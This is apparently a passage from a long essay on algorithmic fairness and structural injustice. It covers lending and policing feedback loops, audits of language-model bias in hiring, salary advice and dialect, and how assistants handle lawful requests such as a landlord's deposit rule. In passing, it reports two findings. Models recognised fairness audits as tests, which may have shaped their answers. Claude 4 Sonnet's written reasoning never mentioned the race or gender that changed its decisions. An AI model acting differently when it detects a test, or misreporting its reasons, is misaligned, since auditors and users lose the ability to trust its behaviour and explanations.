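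A defender of distributive justice can also dispute Kasirzadeh's second step. Rawls's theory is distributive, yet it applies to the basic structure of society, so it could condemn the housing market that shuts Mandy out. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that Rawls's theory is badly suited to racist or sexist outputs because it defines the worst-off as those with the least income or wealth and sets aside the power that some social groups have over others. But Rawls also requires fair equality of opportunity, which a society would not provide if hiring software kept women out of good jobs. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the metrics than of the theories that inspired them.

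A narrow test can be a good one. A test for lead in drinking water can work well without detecting bacteria, though a company that sold it as proof of safe water would be misleading its customers. Equal error rates can show that a bank isn't turning away good borrowers from one group more often than from another. Such unequal treatment would be a serious wrong even in a city with plenty of cheap flats.

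An ordinary lender also cannot reform the housing market. If it stopped lending until prices fell, people like Mandy would probably be worse off. This defence works better for a small credit union than for the company in Kasirzadeh's example, which helped raise house prices. That company may owe Mandy something for doing so, even if it has treated her loan application fairly.

### The same model in different places

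Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, define AI bias as occurring when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, exposing some groups to undeserved burdens and giving others unearned benefits. Bias in this sense cannot be a property of an algorithm alone.

They apply this to medicine, where AI is used to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in every group. At a rich hospital, a specialist also checks the photographs and catches half of the missed cases. A poor hospital has no specialist to do this. The model has the same error rate in both places, but patients with the disease are twice as likely to go undiagnosed at the poor hospital.

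Whether this is bias under Lin and Chen's definition depends on what the poor hospital did before. If it screened nobody, the model has made care less unequal. If it dismissed its specialist to save money, the model has probably made care more unequal. The developer's test results would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to study how each hospital uses the model.

Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, points out that a fairness metric may secure a fair distribution only at one moment and only among people who are able to apply. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from each of two groups, which satisfies a metric called statistical parity. If 500 of every 1,000 people in the first group apply, but only 100 of every 1,000 in the second, the bank makes 300 loans per 1,000 people in the first group and 60 per 1,000 in the second.

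Naudts uses Young's concepts of oppression and domination to describe what such comparisons miss. One form of oppression is marginalisation, which excludes people from social life. Naudts's examples include StreetBump, an app that used motion sensors in residents' phones to report potholes in Boston. Poorer and older residents were less likely to have smartphones, so the city received less information about their streets. A company that can change its algorithm whenever it likes may dominate the people who depend on it, even if it never does, and no test of the current version will measure this.

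Naudts also warns against calling every disadvantage oppression. An algorithm may put someone in a category that matches no social group, such as people who shop late at night. Being denied a loan for that reason could well be unjust, but oppression in Young's sense happens to social groups.

### How small disadvantages add up

People go through many selections in their lives, and each may look acceptable by itself. A rule of thumb in American employment law is that the selection rate for any group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose somebody has to get through five selections, for a college course, an internship, a job, a loan and a flat. Each accepts 80% of candidates from one group and 72% from another. Since 72 is nine-tenths of 80, all five pass the four-fifths test. But 33% of the first group get through all five, compared with 19% of the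 second, which is well below four-fifths. (These figures treat the selections as independent. If all five used the same model, the gap between the groups would be smaller, but the same individuals would fail every time.)

Disadvantages can also grow because one decision changes a person's chances in the next. Zhang and Hosoi modeled this process using loans as an example. Each person in their model belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and has some probability of repaying. The lender approves everyone whose probability is at or above a threshold, which must be the same for both groups. Borrowers' probability of repaying in future rises by *k* when they pay on time and falls by *c* times *k* when they pay late, so *c* measures how harsh the penalty is. Rejected applicants' probabilities don't change.

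Suppose *k* is five percentage points and *c* is 1, so that a late payment lowers a borrower's probability of repaying as much as a timely one raises it. Credit then does most for the people who were already the most likely to repay. On average, a loan raises that probability by four points for someone who starts at 90% and by one point for someone who starts at 60%, but lowers it by one point for someone who starts at 40%.

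Zhang and Hosoi assume that the share of people above any given probability is at least as large in the advantaged group as in the disadvantaged group, and that nobody reaches 0% or 100% in the next round. If the lender chooses the threshold that is best for borrowers, which is 50% in this example, the advantaged group's average rises at least as much as the disadvantaged group's. The gap stays the same or grows, even though the lender applies the same accurate rule to everyone.

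One of their corollaries states that this happens whatever threshold the lender chooses, which is too strong. Suppose everyone in the advantaged group has a 30% chance of repaying, everyone in the disadvantaged group has a 10% chance, and the lender approves anyone above 20%. The advantaged borrowers lose two points on average, because most of them pay late, while the disadvantaged group's average doesn't change. The gap narrows, but only because the loans harmed the people who received them. Zhang and Hosoi write more accurately elsewhere in the paper that changing the threshold either perpetuates the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the worse-off one.

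Over many rounds, some borrowers become certain to repay, and everyone else ends up permanently below the threshold because people without loans cannot show that they would repay one. Modest differences at the start greatly affect the risk of permanent exclusion. With the numbers above, that risk is about 5% for a borrower who starts at 70% and about 27% for one who starts at 60%.

### Softer penalties

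Zhang and Hosoi compare three responses. The lender can change the threshold, or policymakers can soften the penalty for late payment, either for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group. Zhang and Hosoi call both kinds of softer penalty structural interventions, because they change the effects of the lender's decisions. In the example, halving the penalty for everyone would cut the 60% borrower's risk of permanent exclusion from 27% to about 3%, and the 70% borrower's from 5% to less than 0.1%.

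In Zhang and Hosoi's simulations, the best response depends on the groups' starting points, how far policymakers can reduce the penalty, and how much they value equality. Surprisingly, policymakers who care mainly about total gains should often help only the disadvantaged group. This is because the simulations assume that a given effort can reduce the penalty twice as much when it targets one group instead of both, and the disadvantaged group often has more to gain. Policymakers who care mainly about equality may achieve more of what they value by changing the threshold, which generally makes the advantaged group worse off. Many people would take that as a reason to value other things besides equality.

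Zhang and Hosoi also applied the model to mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. They estimated each applicant's risk of late payment from four facts, including the size of the loan and the applicant's debts relative to income. White applicants were ahead of Black applicants in the way the main result requires. But the later rounds were simulated, so the results don't show what happened to real borrowers. The model also reconsiders every applicant in each round, which mortgage lenders don't do, and lenders are usually fairly lenient about a late payment. Zhang and Hosoi think the model may fit renting better, since a single missed payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing. That filing could lower the next screening score of a tenant like Sandy.

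Other models of lending reach different conclusions. In a model by Liu and colleagues, which Zhang and Hosoi summarise, requiring a lender to satisfy a fairness metric sometimes leaves borrowers worse off than unrestricted lending would. In a similar model by Williams and Kolter, unrestricted lending may increase inequality, while fairness rules sometimes narrow the gap between groups. The two models make slightly different assumptions about how a loan affects a borrower's prospects, and choosing between them would require data on real borrowers.

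### Forecasts that produce their own evidence

A decision can also change the data that later decisions rely on. Loi and colleagues mention the standard example from policing, where more patrols lead to more recorded crime, which then seems to justify more patrols.

In the example of the two neighbourhoods with equal drug offences, the police recorded 10 offences in the first and 20 in the second because they patrolled the second twice as heavily. Suppose the police department has 30 patrols, each of which records one offence a year. If it allocates the next year's patrols in proportion to these records, it will again send 10 to the first neighbourhood and 20 to the second, and it will get the same records. Repeating this every year would make the original difference in policing permanent, whatever its cause, even though the forecasts would be perfectly accurate in both neighbourhoods when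 tested against the records.

A more aggressive rule makes the difference grow. If the department moves two patrols a year to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences, the other has no patrols and no recorded offences after five years.

Independent data can break the loop. Suppose the forecasts also include burglaries, and residents of each neighbourhood report 50 a year, however many patrols they see. The records now show 60 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 70 in the second, so the proportional rule sends about 14 patrols to the first and 16 to the second. After a few years, each has almost 15. Such loops are therefore more dangerous for drug offences, which police mostly discover for themselves, than for crimes that victims report.

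These calculations show how a feedback loop can arise, but not how often deployed systems cause one. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same neighbourhoods or borrowers for several years and compare them with similar ones that the system did not affect.

### Where to intervene

To counter such effects, some researchers favour "affirmative" algorithms, which try to correct for injustice. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of lowering risk scores for groups that the police have watched too heavily. Lower scores may be more accurate if arrests overstate how often a group offends. But if the group's higher risk is real and has unjust causes, lower scores will be less accurate, and a judge who knows about the adjustment may reverse it.

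Another response is to change how courts use the prediction, which can also change the effect of an error. In the table of court scores, 40% of the people in the first group who would not reoffend get a high-risk label, compared with 17% in the second. If the label leads to jail, these errors place a heavy extra burden on the first group. If it leads to an offer of housing and drug treatment, the same errors give more people in that group help they may not need. Chouldechova notes that the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a risk score in the American federal courts, is intended for this more supportive use.

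Loi and colleagues give the example of a scarce drug that may work less well for patients in unstable housing, because they have trouble attending appointments or storing the medicine. A hospital that predicts this could give the drug to other people, or it could provide transport and help with housing so that the drug works just as well for these patients. But if the drug works less well because of another illness, this help will not make it more effective.

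Lin and Chen add that there may be areas where nobody should develop or use AI. The case for this seems strongest where a score serves only to punish or exclude people, and where its accuracy depends on unjust conditions that nobody plans to change. But someone still has to make the decision without the score. If Sandy's landlord gives up the screening score, he may go back to asking for three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have.

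## Unequal treatment in what language models say and do

Instead of buying a screening score, Sandy's landlord could paste her application into a chatbot and ask whether to accept it. Nobody chose a target variable for that question. The answer depends on patterns in an enormous amount of text and on what post-training rewarded. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the hospital algorithm's target with what matters, but researchers can't do that here. Instead, they usually run an audit, in which they ask a model the same question many times, change only a sign of who the person is, and compare the answers.

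### Names on CVs

Economists first used fictitious job applications to test human employers for racial discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that the same employer replied to White-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often than to Black-sounding ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the test for fourteen language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they invented four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

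GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and applicants with male names 1.9 points more often than those with female names. No later model significantly favoured White or male applicants. Seven of the thirteen later models clearly favoured applicants with Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and most favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

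In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models CVs with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap in interview rates by race or gender. Real employers often write longer prompts. When the researchers kept the instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black applicants and women. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap remained after the researchers deleted praise for diversity from Meta's description, so such phrases don't seem to explain it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in one setting, but it returned with the 10% limit. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*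 (2026) likewise found that five models favoured women in a Japanese corporate setting, and that telling them to be fair was not enough to prevent this.

The newest models in these audits showed no clear gap by race or gender. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Only the names signalled race and gender, and the models had to rate each case, make a yes-or-no decision or rank it against three others. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a gap after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which effect is larger.

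Part of this result could be because the models recognised that they were being tested. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked later what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, which the models called a test only 2% of the time. These rankings rule out all but a very small racial penalty in hiring, but they are too imprecise to do the same for loans or emergency care.

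The common belief that language models copy employers' preference for White men therefore fits GPT-3.5 much better than its successors, at least where a name is the only clue. But results depend so much on the prompt that an employer can't rely on a published audit and has to test its own prompt on its own vacancies. Audits also become outdated quickly, as companies have released newer models since Vohra and Ravikiran's paper appeared in September 2026, although anyone who has downloaded an open model such as Llama can keep using it for years.

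### Pay

A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest paying them less. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were overall 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most offered her less money.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models, most of them older, estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations, the male versions got the higher average estimate, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. However, the versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in names, titles and pronouns. For example, the man might be "decisive" and the woman "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable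 effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap and the descriptions accounted for the rest, so deleting the names would leave part of the gap in place.

People also ask chatbots for advice on negotiating their pay. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran 80,000 queries on four models: Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The job seekers had the same qualifications and experience, and only first names and pronouns indicated their gender. All four models advised men to ask for more than women, with average differences ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. In an earlier round of 6,000 queries, in which users stated their gender, the difference was $2,408.

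The models also ranked 25 job terms that a job seeker could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the prompts contained nothing about the users' families. These differences closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms fit the traditional roles of caregiver and breadwinner.

Even if women care more about flexible hours on average, Born and colleagues do not accept that this is good personalisation. They argue that a model should not apply a group's average to someone who has said nothing about her preferences, and that workplace norms have helped to shape women's preferences anyway. Personalisation is an even weaker defence of the salary figure, because a woman gains nothing by asking for less money for the same job unless employers punish women who ask for more, which would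 be another injustice.

### What a 2% difference adds up to

Suppose a model tells a man to ask for $60,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $58,800, which is 2% less. Both get what they ask for and stay in the same job for 40 years with a 3% raise every year. She earns $1,200 less in the first year and about $90,000 less over her career. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the career total is worth $48,000 in today's money. The gap grows in dollars because the raises are percentages, but her pay stays 2% below his.

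The percentage grows if they ask for advice more than once. Suppose both change jobs every eight years and ask the model each time. It bases its suggestion on current pay and again takes 2% off for a woman. After the fifth negotiation she earns 9.6% less than he does, and over the 40 years she loses about $304,000, or 6.7% of what he earns.

Few people would follow a chatbot's advice so closely. Born and colleagues did not test whether users take the advice, so any estimate of the total loss is a guess. Suppose a million women each ask a chatbot once, 30% follow its advice, and requesting $1,200 less lowers their pay by only $600. Together they lose $180 million in the first year, an average of $180 for each woman who asked. The total falls to $30 million if only 5% follow the advice, and to zero if their employers have fixed pay scales.

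These figures compare the woman with a man who used the same model. Without it, she might have asked for only $55,000, so the advice could raise her pay and still leave it below his. A single human adviser with the same habit would affect far fewer people, and the adviser's clients could get a second opinion. A second chatbot may not help much, because the gap went in the same direction in all four models in the experiment.

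### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 judge people who write in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules. The researchers gave the models tweets in the dialect, including one that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. The models linked the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary murder trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the defendant used the dialect and 22.8% when the defendant used standard English.

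Somewhat newer models still show dialect bias on the same tweets. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model score 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. When the models scored each tweet separately, the standard versions did better on almost every trait, usually by a small or moderate margin. The gaps generally widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants, and grew by about half for DeepSeek. In separate scoring, the gaps were largest for how articulate, coherent and sophisticated a tweet was, so some of the difference may reflect a judgment about formal writing.

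Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested nineteen models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026, using a similar method with new texts. All nineteen were less likely to call the writer of a short self-introduction hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30 percentage points. Sixteen were also less likely to call the dialect's speakers intelligent, which isn't explained by any good reason an employer may have to want standard English in letters to customers. When only a name signalled race, however, all nineteen rated Black people more hireable than White people, by an average of 3 points. Neither Törnberg nor Kondapally and colleagues repeated the murder trials.

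Dialect can also affect the answers users get. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests came from a user who stated his race or nationality, while others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, and almost never when he wrote in dialect. Refusing to complete an encyclopedia sentence is usually poor service, so the dialect users were better served in this respect. The answers they got were also slightly closer to Wikipedia's text, but more negative on sensitive topics. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect prompts with help from AI, so real speakers might get different answers.

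### Overt and covert bias

A model's bias is overt when it appears in what the model says about a group named in the prompt, and covert when a sign such as dialect triggers it without any mention of the group. Post-training has clearly reduced overt bias. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored how favourable the adjectives each model associated with African Americans were, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the score rose from 0.2 for GPT-3 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, the score was about −1.1 for GPT-3 and −1.0 for GPT-3.5, which is not a significant change.

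*Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, between versions of Llama 3 70B that had the same initial training. Post-training cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it made the model more likely to match "black" with negative words in a word-association test. Some of this may have little to do with race, because the post-trained model seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours. When the prompts included racially distinctive names, the bias rate was 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that further post-training reduced explicit bias in two small Llama models but left implicit bias about the same.

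Naming a group doesn't always reduce bias, though. In the side-by-side test by Kondapally and colleagues, telling DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model which tweet was in which dialect widened the gap.

The effect of post-training on decisions is less certain. Gao et al. and Törnberg suggest that it reversed the earlier name-based bias in hiring decisions. Törnberg adds that names are the easiest sign for an auditor to test, which could explain why the penalty for dialect survived. This is plausible, but neither study compared the same model before and after post-training. Bone et al. made that comparison and saw bias against older applicants grow in one model family.

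A model's stated reasons are also a poor guide to its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. They had more success editing the numbers a model computes while it reads. They measured how these numbers differ on average between groups, such as texts about men and texts about women, and then shifted every applicant's numbers to the midpoint. This kept the gaps between groups below 2.5 points in four open models, but somewhat lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI don't usually give their customers.

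### Defect or structural injustice

An audit can show that a model treats people unequally. A claim of structural injustice also requires showing that a process keeps producing the outcome, that the pattern follows social position, and that the process fails to meet a standard of justice.

The advantage of coming first in a randomly ordered list is only a defect in the model, because it has no connection with social position. An employer can deal with it by shuffling the list and asking the model again. Some apparent discrimination may be this kind of unreliability. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models for ranking CVs can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender.

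For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' notes on 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had two models from 2024 summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often than men's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Rickman warns that women could receive less care as a result, because councils allocate care by need. So far this is a defect in one model, and a council could avoid it by using Llama 3. It would become part of a structural injustice if many councils relied on such summaries and women regularly got less care than men with the same needs.

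*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and others in which nine models made recommendations for 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes, which would add to an advantage that richer patients often already have. All nine followed similar patterns, so switching models would not have solved the problem.

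The dialect results also fit the concept well. Schools and employers have long treated standard English as a sign of education and ability. Their judgments are part of the text from which models learn, and an employer who relies on a model applies them again. The pattern held in all nineteen models Törnberg tested. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is a suitable standard here. It requires that people with the same talent and willingness to work have similar prospects. But most people write their CVs in standard English, so the penalty for dialect may matter mainly where a model is given chat messages or social media posts. Nobody has yet shown how many jobs people miss out on because of this penalty.

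For salary advice, the process would involve families as well as firms. If a woman earns less than her partner, the couple has a financial reason for her to be the one who cuts her hours when they have children, which lowers her later pay. Models then learn from text in which women earn less and do more of the caring, and they repeat the pattern as advice. Fair equality of opportunity again gives a reason to object. The pattern of advice is well established for these four models, but its effect on anyone's pay is still an assumption.

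The same test applies when models favour women or Black applicants. If a model rejects a man because of his gender, he has a good complaint of discrimination, whatever happens to women elsewhere. Men as a group would suffer a structural injustice only if such rejections, added up across employers, seriously threatened their chances of work. A gap of 12 points at every large employer might do that, but a gap of one point would not. No legislature or employer chose the models' preference, and its size can change when somebody pastes a careers page into the prompt. Some people may still welcome it as compensation for past discrimination.

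## What a model should do when ordinary requests add to an unjust pattern

A model could treat every user and applicant alike, show none of the bias that audits measure, and still help keep people like Sandy homeless just by competently doing what its users ask.

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to draft a rule requiring new tenants to pay a deposit of three months' rent. The law where he lives allows this, and most landlords he knows have the same rule. His last tenant left owing him $3,000. He rents out one flat for $1,200 a month, so a new tenant would have to pay a deposit of $3,600. Someone who can save $100 a month would need three years to save that much.

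One landlord's deposit rule doesn't obviously wrong anyone, because an applicant without the money can try the next landlord. When thousands of landlords have the same rule, she is in Sandy's situation. The deposits don't cause the shortage of flats, but they make people with no savings much more likely to be the ones who go without.

### The argument from preferences

One argument for training the assistant to do more than obey runs as follows:

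1. Developers train models on what people write, request and prefer.
2. Unjust conditions formed some of these preferences.
3. A model that satisfies such preferences helps to maintain those conditions.
4. So developers have reason to train models not simply to satisfy them.

The first premise is broadly true, but developers already make exceptions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), who argue in *Position* for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, point out that raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. Developers treat the resulting flattery as a defect and try to remove it, even though raters favoured it.

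Kazeev and Phan also give evidence for the second premise. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions rather than defects of character. If a man's neighbours all found work through a cousin, it is sensible for him to ask an assistant to help him write to his own cousin. The landlord has adapted too, perhaps to slow courts and to a market where he alone bears the loss when a tenant can't pay.

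However, a preference can come from unjust conditions without helping to maintain them. Sandy wants a cheap flat near the mall partly because she has fared so badly in the housing market, and an assistant that finds her one does no harm. Workers may want a union because their employer exploits them. The unjust origin of a preference therefore does little to show that satisfying it maintains the injustice, and the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

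That premise is weak when the landlord has already made up his mind. He can copy a deposit clause from a free template in ten minutes, so the assistant's help makes almost no difference. The same is true of a thousand such landlords if all of them would have used the same clause anyway.

A model's reason to avoid adding to an unjust pattern is much stronger when a landlord leaves the size of the deposit open. Suppose 1,000 landlords ask for "a standard lease", and the model sets the deposit at three months' rent because most leases in its training data do. If 200 of them had no firm view and would otherwise have settled for one month, the model has raised the deposit on 200 flats.

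The conclusion is modest because a reason can be outweighed. The landlord has a legitimate interest in getting his rent, and an assistant that argued about every lawful request would be useless. "Not simply satisfying" a preference could mean refusing, or just adding one sentence to the draft.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have long worried about satisfying adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to restricted options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thinks this adjustment happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. He uses the idea to argue against utilitarianism. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a society can satisfy their wants while giving them very little.

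The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest, because she thought that was just how things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and to hold property, rather than rely on what people say they want. People should remain free not to use these capabilities.

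This invites the charge of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to the assumption that people with adaptive preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may know that she is hungry, and may be trading food for his support. Khader criticizes only preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to work out with the people concerned what should change.

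Her view gives sensible advice about Sandy. Suppose Sandy asks an assistant to write a message accepting the one-bedroom flat where she will sleep on a fold-out bed. She probably still wants a bedroom, but this flat is the best she can get. If the assistant refused because she deserves better, she could end up without a flat. It could instead write the message and mention a charity that lends deposits, which would add to her options without overruling her. The assistant also sees only a few lines of text, so it can't easily judge her deeper wishes.

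The landlord's case is different because he has not given up wanting anything, so his preference is not adaptive in Elster's sense. Interfering with his rule would not be paternalism either, because it would be for other people's sake. The literature on adaptive preferences explains why satisfied users are weak evidence that a model does no harm, but not what an assistant should do when a user's lawful request burdens somebody else.

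### Assistants that hold their users to the past

Assistants increasingly remember their users, which could make the third premise more plausible. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people whose values change while each relies on a personal assistant. At every step, a user's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards whatever suits current social conditions. They also move a fraction *a* of the way towards the assistant's picture of the user, which itself moves a fraction *r* of the way towards the user's values. If conditions change at a steady speed, and other people's influence is left aside, the user ends up behind them by

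lag = (*a* + *r*) / (*r* × *w*) steps.

With the researchers' default settings (*w* = 0.05, *a* = 0.1, *r* = 0.1), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant's influence. If the assistant's influence rises to 0.5, the lag is 120 steps. If its influence stays at 0.1 but it updates its picture five times as fast, the lag falls to 24. So the main danger is an assistant that is both influential and out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call the result value lock-in.

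Suppose landlords in a city are gradually lowering deposits from three months' rent to one. An assistant with a landlord's old lease in its memory will propose three months again, and he may accept without thinking about it.

The model contains no data on real users. Success in it also means fitting current conditions, whether or not they are just. If the city were moving from one month to three, an assistant that held its users back would count as a failure, although it would be helping people like Sandy. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. Their result is a good reason for assistants to check old preferences before acting on them, but it cannot show which new ones to encourage.

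### Doing what the law allows

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the thinking behind the company's published rules for its models, gives a fairly clear answer in the landlord's case. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should follow a chain of command, in which the company's rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. OpenAI thinks it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed only instructions that fitted the company's view of what is good for society.

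One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and asking the user first to justify selling tobacco breaks the rules. A deposit does far less harm than cigarettes, so the model should write the landlord's clause without lecturing him.

Other parts of OpenAI's rules seem stricter but probably still allow the landlord's request. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Thousands of deposit rules do exclude people on a large scale, but the wording suggests somebody who uses a model in order to exclude, such as a company with 50,000 flats that wants a rule to keep out single parents, whereas the landlord just wants his rent. An earlier version, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes rules called "Uphold fairness"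 and "Assume an objective point of view". Most people would think that a deposit that is the same for every applicant satisfies the fairness rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and mention no change on fairness or politics.

This approach is predictable, and it leaves hard choices to lawmakers, whom voters can remove. But obeying the law cannot prevent an injustice that lawful conduct produces.

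### Telling the landlord about other people

Anthropic gives its models more room for judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al., 2026) compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Anthropic wants Claude to take care with requests that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society, considering how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. Fair treatment of individuals and protection of vulnerable groups appear in a long, unranked list of values, alongside personal autonomy and the rule of law.

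The same document warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. It allows Claude to comply while honestly expressing concern. So Claude should almost certainly write the landlord's clause, and may mention the effect on applicants. The comparison with a contractor helps little further, because a contractor follows a safety code that others wrote, and the landlord's city has no such code for deposits.

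Anthropic comes close to the structural problem when it suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send Claude the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and a few may be malicious, so the best answer depends on the mix of people asking.

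With the deposit rule, all 1,000 landlords may have decent motives. The harm comes from the combined effect of their rules, so looking for the malicious few will not reveal it. The exercise would also have to cover what happens to applicants if all 1,000 landlords use the answer. That would be a natural extension but a difficult one, because a model would have to know a good deal about the local housing market.

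A useful remark would probably appeal to the landlord's own interests. Suppose one tenant in ten leaves owing three months' rent or more. Requiring a three-month deposit instead of a one-month deposit then saves him $2,400 each time this happens, which averages $240 per tenancy, or six days' rent. If the rule deters so many applicants that the flat stands empty for an extra week, he loses money. The assistant could tell him this and suggest letting tenants pay the deposit in instalments.

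This advice fails where deposits do the most harm. In a city as short of flats as Sandy's, someone with $3,600 will take the flat the same day, and an honest assistant would have to admit that the rule costs the landlord nothing. It could still mention that many reliable people don't have that much money. If 5% of 1,000 landlords responded by accepting instalments, 50 flats would open up to people without savings. The 5% is a guess, and landlords who saw the same remark every time would soon stop reading it.

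### A fixed moral floor

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no user's or culture's preferences can override. A model should aim to solve the user's actual problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, it should adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values. The standard clearly rules out helping somebody bribe an official, even where nearly everyone pays bribes.

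The landlord's rule is above the floor because it is lawful and involves no deception. Kazeev and Phan leave room for legitimate disagreement on questions like how to balance his risk against other people's access to housing, because no external benchmark settles them. Under their standard, though, the assistant may not leave out unwelcome facts to win his approval, so if he asks whether his rule keeps out reliable tenants, it should give him a straight answer.

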